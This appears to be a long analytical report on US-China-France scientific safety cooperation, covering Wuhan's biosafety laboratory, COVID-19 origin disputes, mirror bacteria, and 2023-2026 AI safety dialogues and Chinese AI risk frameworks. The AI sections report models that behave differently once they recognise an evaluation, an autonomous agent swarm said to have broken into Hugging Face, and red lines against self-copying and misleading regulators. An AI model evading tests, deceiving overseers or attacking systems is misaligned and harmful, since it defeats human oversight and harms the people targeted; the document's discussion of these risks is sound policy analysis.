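In November 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations on laboratories that handle disease-causing microbes. These gave laboratory safety a legal basis, and ministries added rules on construction, accreditation, waste and permission to work with particular microbes. *Mining and quantitative evaluation of the laboratory biosafety policy in China*, a review of 137 national policies, found that the number of policies rose markedly after the 2003 SARS epidemic. Yuan thought in 2019 that the laboratory regulations covered everything necessary but that enforcement was still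 too weak. In 2020 China passed a general Biosafety Law, which *Enhancing laboratory biosafety management* describes as the country's first systematic legislation on biosafety.

### How France helped to build the Wuhan laboratory

Presidents Jacques Chirac of France and Hu Jintao of China signed two agreements on infectious diseases in 2004. The second, in October, allowed France to transfer the parts and know-how for a level 4 laboratory. In return, China promised to improve its laws on holding and moving dangerous germs, "drawing on French regulations". China's State Council issued its regulations a month later. It had been drafting them since at least July, so the SARS infections explain them better than the French agreement does.

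*The strange saga of how France helped build Wuhan's top-security virus lab*, an investigation by Laske and Massey for the French news site Mediapart, describes strong opposition to the project from French defence officials. The officials feared that China would copy the laboratory for its army, and doubted that France could monitor what happened inside. Laske and Massey give no evidence that the army took over the laboratory. Several of their sources were unnamed officials who spoke after the pandemic had begun, when they had good reason to recall their doubts.

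The Lyon architects who designed their city's level 4 laboratory also designed Wuhan's. A French company installed the containment systems, and a Chinese firm did most of the building work. The rules caused more trouble. In 2006 China agreed to write international standards into its law with help from two French agencies, but one French official later complained that the Chinese did not distinguish accidents from malicious acts, perhaps because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Officials also asked their managers what France would do if China broke its promises, and learned that there was no plan.

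The French side was responsible for some of the failures. Alain Mérieux, the industrialist who co-chaired the steering committee, complained around the start of 2010 that unqualified French staff had approved technical documents and that the training was badly planned. He warned of a "serious biological accident" if the laboratory opened under these conditions. A senior foreign ministry official wrote that his complaints were largely accurate.

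Builders finished the laboratory in January 2015. After two years of tests and Chinese accreditation, Bernard Cazeneuve, the French prime minister, opened it in February 2017. He announced one million euros over five years for joint work that was supposed to involve about 50 French scientists.

| What France and China planned | What happened |
|---|---|
| A building and containment systems based on Lyon's | Finished in 2015 |
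| Training in Lyon | Nine Chinese staff spent three weeks each inside the Lyon laboratory |
| About 50 French scientists involved in Wuhan | None took up a place |
| A joint committee to plan and review research | Last met in June 2016, before the opening |

Hervé Raoul, the director of the Lyon laboratory, accepted a seat on a scientific council in Wuhan, but to his knowledge it never met. He made several visits to the building France had helped to construct there and thought it rather well designed. He never saw it in use, however, so he could not judge how the staff worked.

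Some French help continued. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that René Courcol, a French quality expert, had worked with the laboratory since 2017 under the cooperation agreement. He said he had helped it meet Chinese and international standards. According to a cable described by CNN (2020), a French official told American diplomats in April 2018 that French biosafety training would continue.

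It is unclear which side did more to end the wider cooperation. China certified the laboratory on its own, and French officials believed they had lost all control over it. The head of INSERM, the French medical research institute that runs the Lyon laboratory, refused to provide new technical support because nobody could monitor its use. French authorities also turned down repeated Chinese requests for virus samples from Lyon. A level 4 laboratory needs such samples for medical research, but they are also the part of the cooperation that would help a weapons programme most. Roselyne Bachelot, a former French health minister, wondered whether China had shut France out or French politicians had lost interest.

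### The laboratory's own training programme

Nine people each trained for three weeks inside the Lyon laboratory, a combined 27 weeks. In *Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory User Training Program, China*, Xia, Huang and colleagues (2019) count only four staff who trained in Lyon, plus two at the Galveston National Laboratory in Texas and one in Geelong, Australia. They may have left out people who no longer worked in Wuhan, since they say that these seven became the main instructors for everyone else.

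The instructors' programme, which began in 2017, works as follows:

1. Applicants must already have experience at lower levels, particularly level 3, and pass medical and security checks.
2. They take classes chosen from 14 topics of about 45 minutes each, and must score more than 90 per cent in an examination.
3. They practise in a mock laboratory with sealed doors, air hoses and a chemical shower, but no germs. They learn to check a suit, clean up a spill and respond to an alarm.
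4. They work in the real laboratory under a mentor for a set number of hours and entries.
5. The director certifies them at one of three grades. Staff in the lowest grade may enter only with a mentor or other expert, those in the middle grade may enter alone, and those in the highest may also teach.

A trainee who took every class would spend only ten and a half hours in the classroom, so most of the learning takes place in a protective suit. The course is the best evidence that the foreign training had a lasting effect, because the laboratory turned a few visits into a program it could run itself. But Xia and colleagues all worked in Wuhan, and they described the course's design without reporting how many accidents or near misses the laboratory had.

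### Staffing and upkeep

In a January 2018 cable, *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory*, the US Embassy in Beijing reported that a "serious shortage of appropriately trained technicians and investigators" was limiting how much research the new laboratory could do. Galveston staff were reportedly helping to train technicians, and a person whose name is redacted said that more help from the United States and international organisations would be welcome. The embassy also reported that China had approved research on Ebola virus but had not let the institute import any, so the French refusal to send samples was not the only obstacle.

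In 2019 Yuan described similar problems across China. He wrote that owners generally neglected maintenance costs and that some level 3 laboratories had almost no operating budget or none. Most high-level laboratories lacked specialised safety managers and engineers, and part-time researchers filled some of these jobs, which made it hard to spot hazards early. His remark about budgets concerned level 3 laboratories, so it is not evidence that the level 4 laboratory in Wuhan was short of money.

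*The study of biosafety risk identification and analysis for facilities*, a more recent Chinese paper on level 3 laboratories, still reports that they have few specialists, import key equipment and give less attention to maintaining their facilities than to staff and experiments. The Americans who upgraded Russian nuclear sites had also found that equipment was easier to install than to maintain. China planned to have five to seven level 4 laboratories by 2025, so it needed to train many more people than a few foreign visits would allow.

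### Meetings between the academies

From 2015 the US National Academies organised regular meetings on laboratory safety and new diseases with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other Chinese bodies. The National Academies' *U.S. - China Bilateral Dialogue on the Challenges of Emerging Infections* lists the participants. Directors of Chinese level 4 laboratories met current and former directors of American ones, along with former military specialists in biological defence. They discussed how to run such laboratories, and later how to limit the risks of gene editing in research on germs. Tianjin University (2019) reported that the fourth workshop took place in January 2019 at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute, which had a level 4 laboratory.

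After a meeting in the United States in January 2018, the directors of the Galveston and Wuhan institutes signed an agreement to make future joint work easier. That October, Yuan and James Le Duc of Galveston published an editorial in *Science* about a network of safe laboratories. The National Academy of Sciences' *U.S. China Dialogue on the Challenges of Emerging Infections* (2019), a draft plan for another meeting, notes that the leaders of the institutes behind China's three level 4 laboratories supported the idea. The planners hoped to meet in Kunming in October or November 2019. The contacts were growing closer weeks before the first known COVID-19 cases, but the network was still a plan.

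### The Tianjin guidelines

Chinese and American experts worked on a code of conduct for biologists. Tianjin University's biosafety centre drafted the original proposal, which China and Pakistan submitted in 2016 to a conference of the Biological Weapons Convention. From January 2021 the centre rewrote it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies. They kept in close contact with the American State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. Scientists from more than 20 countries commented on drafts.

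The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists set out ten short principles for others to build into their own codes. Under these, scientists should obey the law, consider how others might misuse their work, teach their students about the risks and take care over what they publish, and institutions should monitor risky projects. The guidelines contain no secrets and nothing that would help a weapons designer, but they don't teach anybody how to run a laboratory safely.

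China sent the guidelines to the United Nations with the *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2021). The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed them and urged the members of the Biological Weapons Convention to do the same. Endorsements are weak evidence of use, because an academy can approve a principle without any laboratory changing its practice.

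### The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

Scientists have proposed two main explanations for how the pandemic began. The virus may have passed to people from wild or farmed animals, or it may have escaped during research. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals, but nobody has found an infected animal from before the outbreak. The Wuhan Institute of Virology collected and studied related bat viruses, but nobody has shown that it had the virus that caused the pandemic. Shi Zhengli, who led that research, said she had checked her laboratory's records and found no match.

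A WHO advisory group judged in June 2025 that the available evidence pointed more towards an animal source for Covid-19. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not supplied information the group had requested. American intelligence agencies disagreed with each other. The CIA, for example, favoured a laboratory origin in January 2025, but with low confidence. *Lab Leak* (White House, 2025) presents a laboratory leak as established. The release of the American health official Anthony Fauci's diaries revived the dispute in July 2026, according to *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026).

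The embassy cable became part of this argument after a newspaper columnist revealed it in April 2020. Members of the Trump administration and Congress cited its remark about untrained staff as evidence of a laboratory leak. The remark concerned the level 4 laboratory, but Laske and Massey report that the institute studied coronaviruses in its level 3 laboratory, so the remark is little guide to how the institute handled them. Still, politicians had used a request for safety training against the institute, and the next laboratory director who is short of trained staff may hesitate to tell a foreign visitor.

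The French exchanges had stalled years before the dispute, so it cannot explain their failure. Some other contact continued after it began. An email published by U.S. Right to Know (2022), an American campaign group, contains Zoom links for a meeting of the academies' dialogue on Tuesday and Wednesday, 13 and 14 October, which matches the 2020 calendar. The Tianjin guidelines were also completed during the dispute. The South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese diplomat presented them in Geneva while the two governments were arguing about the pandemic's origin.

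Practical laboratory work was more vulnerable. Travel restrictions stopped visits, and in 2023 the US health department barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years. As after the Cox Report, contact became politically risky for safety work as well as for the research that had caused the controversy.

### American rules in 2026

In July 2026 the American government issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which stops federal funding for what it considers the riskiest biological research, at home and abroad. Funders may not pay, for example, for experiments that make germs spread more easily or evade the immune system. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports that the policy also bars federal money for researchers in China and some other countries, and requires funders to review safety standards at foreign institutions in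 overseas projects. Agencies had 120 days to write detailed instructions, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start.

Two other measures apply beyond biology. The National Science Foundation used to decide case by case whether its grant holders could work with Chinese institutions on American restricted lists. In July it announced a complete ban on working with these institutions or their employees, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). A rule proposed by the White House budget office would go further. American law has barred scientists from using NASA money for joint projects with China since 2011, and the rule would extend this ban to every federal agency. Congress had delayed the rule from October to December,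 according to an August summary of Washington Post reporting by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026).

These rules concern money and joint research, so they do not necessarily stop an American from giving a safety talk in China. But the earlier meetings depended on people who knew each other through research, and on institutions that receive federal grants. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the July policy was a step towards holding the rest of the world to American standards. For research in the United States, he favored spending on safer buildings and better training over risking a ban on useful work.

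### The warning against mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make some mirror molecules. The American and Chinese state science foundations have both paid for work in this direction.

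In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other predators that normally keep bacteria in check might not attack it either. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. A few scientists had raised this danger in *Science* as early as 1992, but the new warning came with a technical report of about 300 pages.

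Zhang Weiwen, the head of the Tianjin centre that had drafted the biosecurity guidelines, was among the Chinese scientists who helped to write the warning about mirror bacteria. Tianjin University publicised the findings, including the advice that research on countermeasures should not involve making mirror organisms or their essential precursors. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agreed that nobody should make mirror bacteria.

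The Institut Pasteur in Paris co-hosted the first international conference on mirror life in June 2025. UESTC's *Professor Lei Ruipeng Attends Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life* (2025) reports that Lei, a Chinese ethicist, joined discussions on the ethics of the research. At a meeting in Washington that October, participants discussed how safety rules and public debate might develop alongside the science, rather than whether anyone should do such work at all, according to the Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). The American academies also held a workshop and published its proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026).

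Scientists may not all agree. In the technology newsletter article *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?*, Anderson (2026) wrote that the Chinese scientist leading the field did not want to stop. This claim comes from a single source, but one determined laboratory would be enough to make the warning fail.

A rule against making mirror bacteria is about as simple as a safety rule can be. Scientists can share it in a published article, as they can the idea of a coded lock, and a laboratory needs no foreign training to follow it. It is much harder to check that every laboratory complies, or to agree which mirror molecules bring scientists too close to making such a bacterium. Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had yet banned the research by law and that scientists disagreed about a ban. The American policy of July forbids federal funding for the research and also cuts off federal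 money for researchers in China.

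## Meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, and the government talks of 2026

Chinese and Western AI researchers have met since 2023 to discuss what AI systems should never be able to do. They have also agreed on research priorities and contributed to a shared review of the evidence. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments opened talks on some of the same subjects. The scientists have published several joint texts, but nobody has shown publicly that a test procedure or containment method passed from one country to the other at their meetings.

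### Four channels and their texts

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. The conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. At each meeting, a small group of senior scientists and governance experts spends a few days negotiating a short statement, which they sign as individuals. At Ditchley, the signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

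In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed five red lines. No AI system, they wrote, should be able to do any of the following or act in these ways:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- greatly help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

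In Venice that September, the group discussed how governments should prepare for an AI emergency. In Shanghai in July 2025, it called for red lines that others could verify.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Participants talk in private, and one of their few public products is a glossary of AI terms. American and Chinese nuclear scientists had also needed a glossary, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In an AI crisis, a Chinese official who mistook a warning about an accident for one about an attack could make matters much worse. In *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast recorded at a United Nations conference, R. David Edelman drew on seven years in the dialogue to argue that such talks should continue despite the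 rivalry.

More than 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025. They came from universities, government institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Chinese participants included researchers from Tsinghua. The organisers revised a draft using the participants' comments and published it that May as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It divides the work into three parts: assessing the risks of a system, building systems that do what their designers intend, and controlling them once they are in use. It argues that even competitors have reason to share some of this research, just as rival aircraft makers share safety information.

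The International AI Safety Report is the largest of these projects. Governments launched it at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, which both the United States and China attended. Bengio chairs a group of about 100 experts who review published research. An advisory panel comments on drafts; its members, including a Chinese member, are nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations. The report describes the evidence and does not recommend policies. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

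### The red line on cyberattacks

The Beijing group wrote that no AI system should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The statement's signatories included Bengio, Russell, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. Three months earlier, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had listed cybersecurity among the dangers the company would track.

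The signatories wanted developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the lines, and mentioned experiments, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do it, but the statement does not describe a test. Anyone running an experiment would still have to decide how large a loss is serious, which targets and tools the system gets, and how much human help it can receive before the attack stops being autonomous.

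They would also have to decide how many failures are enough. Suppose a system attacks a practice network 100 times and fails every time. A system that succeeds 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of failing all 100 attempts (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the evaluators can rule out only success rates above roughly 3 per cent. If criminals then used the system for 10,000 attacks of the same difficulty, as many as 300 might succeed. The calculation assumes that the system tries as hard in the test as it would outside, but the 2026 International AI Safety Report warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use.

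No leading developer is known to have adopted the line as written. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made a related promise at a summit in Seoul. Each company would set its own threshold for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a system if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. The promise allows a company to build a system with dangerous abilities if it thinks its safeguards are good enough, whereas the Beijing group wanted no system to have the ability.

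Events in 2026 made the difference important. In April, Anthropic released Mythos, a model that Chow (2026) describes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* as having "unprecedented cyberattack capabilities". Lim and Kok reported that an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Either event could plausibly count as a breach of the red line. But without an agreed measure of harm or autonomy, a company could dispute that, and no institution is responsible for settling the dispute.

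Governments have not adopted the red line either. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures called for an international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026. The short passages on AI that the US and Chinese governments published after their September 2026 summit do not list any forbidden abilities.

Molecular biologists got much faster results from their 1975 meeting at Asilomar. The National Institutes of Health adopted their provisional rules the next day. Many of the biologists ran the experiments they were restricting, and the agency funded much of the work and could withhold its grants. By contrast, most of the scientists who signed the Beijing statement did not control a frontier AI system. The Asilomar organisers also matched each level of risk to equipment that a laboratory could install and working habits that it could teach.

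### What a transfer of technique would look like

An agreed list of research priorities can help scientists choose a problem and find colleagues who work on it, but it does not solve the problem. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, asked an audience at Brookings in October 2026, "How do you actually build sandboxes that are actually going to constrain these models?" A sandbox is a closed computing environment for testing a system. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Sheehan thought technical exchanges could improve such practices without either side accepting binding limits. He also suggested discussing how to test for loss of control, and how to test systems that behave differently once they recognise an evaluation.

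Scientists in rival states can already share some testing techniques without meeting. The British government's AI safety institute published its Inspect software for evaluations in 2024, and a Chinese laboratory can download it. The software runs the tests and records the scores, but the evaluators still have to judge whether a low score means that the system lacks the ability or that they gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. The Glasgow physicists who kept measuring low values for sapphire had a similar problem, and working beside a member of the Moscow group helped them solve it.

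Joint testing of the same model would be the nearest equivalent in AI. American and British institutes have done this with each other, but Chinese and Western scientists mostly pass on ideas and documents through their four channels. That may be enough for simple techniques, but a few days of negotiating a statement are unlikely to teach the skill of getting a reliable result as well as weeks at the same machine would. Chinese laboratories have since written their own risk frameworks, but a shared vocabulary in those documents would not show that the meetings taught anyone how to run the tests.

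### From Beijing in May to New York in September

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in almost nine years. Accounts differ on what he and Xi settled about AI. Chow reported that they agreed to a new round of government talks on AI safety, with few details. Lim and Kok wrote that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. Both accounts could be right if the leaders agreed in principle and left the rest to their officials. A commentary from Fudan University's centre for AI governance (Fudan University, 2026) described the meeting as moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

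By July both governments were preparing to discuss AI at a second summit. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, according to Asia Times (2026). American officials were meanwhile accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. On 8 September three American agencies named six firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and alleged "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's output. China called the accusation groundless.

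On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how the system would work. Both men mainly handle economic policy, and they discussed AI during wider trade talks. The talks did not cover US export controls on AI chips, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

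### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. On 25 September the American analysts Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. Each government described the agreement to talk in its own summary of the visit, but neither announced a treaty or any detailed rules.

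*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' summaries, which differ. The White House called the new body the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said its next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place in November. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to replace it. The Chinese government kept using it, at least in English. The wording probably made no practical difference, but governments that publish different names for the subject of their talks may also describe an incident differently.

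Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. The term might cover an AI system that breaks into a foreign company's computers, a stolen model, or a dangerous result in a test that harmed nobody. A government that reported such a test result would reveal a weakness to its rival, and perhaps an ability the rival did not know about.

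The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

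### Shenzhen and the position in December

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent came closest to promising an exchange of safety techniques. He said the two sides expected to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

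Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that Trump told NBC both leaders wanted at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what these would be.

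Bessent described one result in more detail. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that the leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview he spoke of "major military actions" and then of launching a "major military operation". A rule covering any military decision would require a human to take part whenever a missile defence system picked a target, while a rule about launching major operations might cover only the order to begin an attack. He also said the agreement included other safeguards but did not list them in the remarks Reuters reported.

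He also did not mention any exchange of testing methods in those remarks, although he had predicted one ten days earlier. Officials may have exchanged methods in private. As of early December, however, the two governments have announced only that they recognize common risks and will keep talking, which is coordination in Bucknall and colleagues' sense. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

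### Whether the scientists influenced the governments

Several items in the official talks resemble earlier proposals by scientists:

| What scientists proposed | What the governments announced in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and emergency plans (Venice, 2024) | A channel for AI incidents, with no public definition of an incident |
| Developers should demonstrate safety (Beijing, 2024) | An American plan to exchange methods of testing models before release |
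| Human control of advanced AI (Shanghai, 2025) | A spoken agreement to involve humans in military decisions |
| Five red lines (Beijing, 2024) | Nothing comparable |
| A third of AI research budgets for safety (Ditchley, 2023) | Nothing comparable |

The governments took up the vaguer items, which would commit them to the least. Nobody has to use a channel just because it exists, but a red line or a spending rule would restrict the companies that each government wants to see win.

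The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because officials could have found these ideas elsewhere. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. American policy required human involvement in nuclear decisions by 2022, two years before Biden and Xi agreed on the principle. In the week of the Washington summit, OpenAI called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

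The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is a plausible route, since for seven years it has brought together people with access to both governments. Shortly before the summit, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre that hosts it, described a useful notification system. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he said the governments should name the responsible departments, specify which incidents require notice and arrange regular discussions between officials and technical experts. But Bessent had already made his proposal, so these remarks cannot have inspired it. As with the Soviet coded locks, a historian would need a draft or an official's testimony to credit the private talks with the proposal. The participants' discretion helps them speak frankly but also makes that evidence harder to find.

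The more practical parts of Sun's advice are missing from what the governments have published. Officials could still adopt them, and the experts who have spent years discussing the terms would then be useful regardless of who had the original idea.

### The case for the meetings

Supporters mostly make modest claims. Sheehan thought the best near-term outcome would be something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which each side starts with limited information about incidents, including ones already public, and adds more over time. He especially valued the official dialogue, because others in China know they may take part when the top of the government has approved. Official approval also mattered in the earlier nuclear cases. Chinese weapons scientists could not meet Americans without permission, and the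 Soviet and American teams in Nevada began to trust each other only after their leaders had sent them there.

Sun argued, in Lim and Kok's report, that an alert system does not require trust in advance, because both sides need only accept that they share vulnerabilities. The argument is reasonable for alerts but applies less well to testing methods, because a laboratory that shows a rival how it tests for dangerous abilities has to worry about what the rival will do with the tests.

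The gap between the two countries' models has also narrowed. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind American ones on benchmark scores, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. If the estimate is right, American secrets are less valuable to Chinese developers, and American scientists can learn more from Chinese safety work. But a government may also guard a small lead more closely than a large one, since in Collins's study of lasers the most helpful British laboratory was the one well ahead.

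Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, gave a more competitive reason for talking. At an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July, she said dialogue helps the US government see where Chinese AI is going, including "what are their successes and failures". She warned that Americans who cut themselves off would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

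### The critics' case

Chu's argument also gives China a reason to be careful. If American officials value the talks as a source of intelligence, a Chinese scientist has good reason not to discuss a failed safety test, the kind of result other laboratories most need to hear about. American critics can make the same complaint about China, as the Cox committee did about Chinese nuclear scientists. Both concerns are plausible, since Soviet and American delegations brought intelligence agents to the joint nuclear tests.

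There is little public evidence that the AI meetings have caused harm. Their main products are public, and the participants do not hand over models. The alleged distillation did not depend on scientists' meetings, because a company can collect a rival model's output by using the model. Private conversations could still reveal which research directions look promising, much as negative guidance did for French warhead designers. Legal restrictions on technical exchange may also discourage people from going beyond published work, and these restrictions would matter more if the two sides began to test systems together.

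The AI statements bind nobody. When a scientist signs one, the scientist's employer or government can ignore it without consequence. At the Asilomar conference, Alexander Bayev said that the Soviet delegation agreed with the consensus. His government was secretly putting the new genetics to military use at the time. Nothing suggests that the Chinese or Western signatories of the AI statements are acting similarly, but the precedent shows that a scientist's signature reveals little about a state's programme.

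Lim and Kok also quote Manoj Harjani, a Singaporean researcher, who thought the alert system was achievable but doubted that the governments would use it effectively. In 1999, for example, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Harjani added that the plan left out the private sector, and that companies on both sides would keep competing. Companies run most frontier AI systems and would usually be the first to notice an incident, so the speed of an alert between governments would depend on how quickly companies report to them.

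James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejected the comparison with arms control for now. He said the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations. He thought they could discuss standards, principles and guidelines instead. American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem in the 1980s, when they argued over the size of nuclear tests. They made progress after each side let the other bring instruments to a test site. American and Chinese AI laboratories have not publicly agreed to anything like this.

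## AI risk frameworks and tests in Chinese laboratories

Chinese laboratories had been using Western methods of testing AI models for more than a year when Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected China and the United States to share such methods. They had downloaded software, run published tests and cited the papers behind them. Their reports record much of this, so the spread of evaluation methods is easier to trace than that of coded locks. The reports contain much less about what scientists told each other in person.

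### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. Version 2.0 followed in July 2026. The framework has two kinds of threshold. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. These lines divide models into three zones:

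- **Green:** the developer can release the model and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses the model.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk.

Evaluators judge a model's risk by where people would use it, who might misuse it and what it can do. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the first report of tests under the framework, applies these criteria to cyberattacks. The attacker could be a criminal who wants to work faster or a state-sponsored group with its own stock of undisclosed software flaws, and the same model would add different dangers in each case.

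Western companies had started writing similar policies about two years earlier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by an American non-profit that tests AI models, lists what these policies have in common, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection of the model's weights against theft, safeguards on its use, and conditions for halting a release. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A later edition lists twelve companies with such policies, none of them Chinese. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is useful for comparing risk areas.

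| Element | Western company frameworks | Chinese frameworks and tests | Taken over, changed or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk areas** | OpenAI: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks; manipulation; loss of control | Mostly the same |
| **Collusion** | Not one of OpenAI's four areas | Fraud by groups of AI agents | Added |
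| **Thresholds** | Abilities that would cause severe harm without new safeguards | A yellow line before each red line, with the user and setting taken into account | Changed |
| **Tests** | Public tests, such as the hacking contest CyBench, and private ones | CyBench and other public tests, then the laboratory's own PACEbench | Taken over, then extended |
| **Response** | New safeguards, or a halt until they are ready | Controlled release in the yellow zone, suspension in the red | Much the same |
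| **Weights** | Protection against theft | For models with public weights, precautions before release | Changed |

Shanghai AI Lab cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when it introduces the idea of frontier risks. It also cites Google for the distinction between AI that helps a human attacker and AI that carries out an attack itself. These citations are stronger evidence of borrowing than the similar lists of dangers, which the Chinese authors could have drawn up independently because cyberattacks and biological weapons are obvious places to start.

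The frameworks also differ in whom they govern. A company's policy covers its own models, at least on paper. Shanghai AI Lab mainly tests other developers' models, so it could place one in the red zone without being able to stop its release.

### Changes for open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In the laboratory's February 2026 tests, six of the eight Chinese models were open-weight, compared with one of the five Western models. Several precautions in the Western policies assume that the developer keeps the weights and can block a user or withdraw the model. After an open release, the developer can do neither, and users can remove the safeguards with further training.

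Concordia AI wrote a companion framework with Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, though the thresholds could be higher if society were better able to withstand the harm. It also recommends that developers test the most dangerous version of a model that a skilled attacker could make. Testers would try to train away the model's safeguards, edit its weights and draw out its most dangerous abilities before anyone else could.

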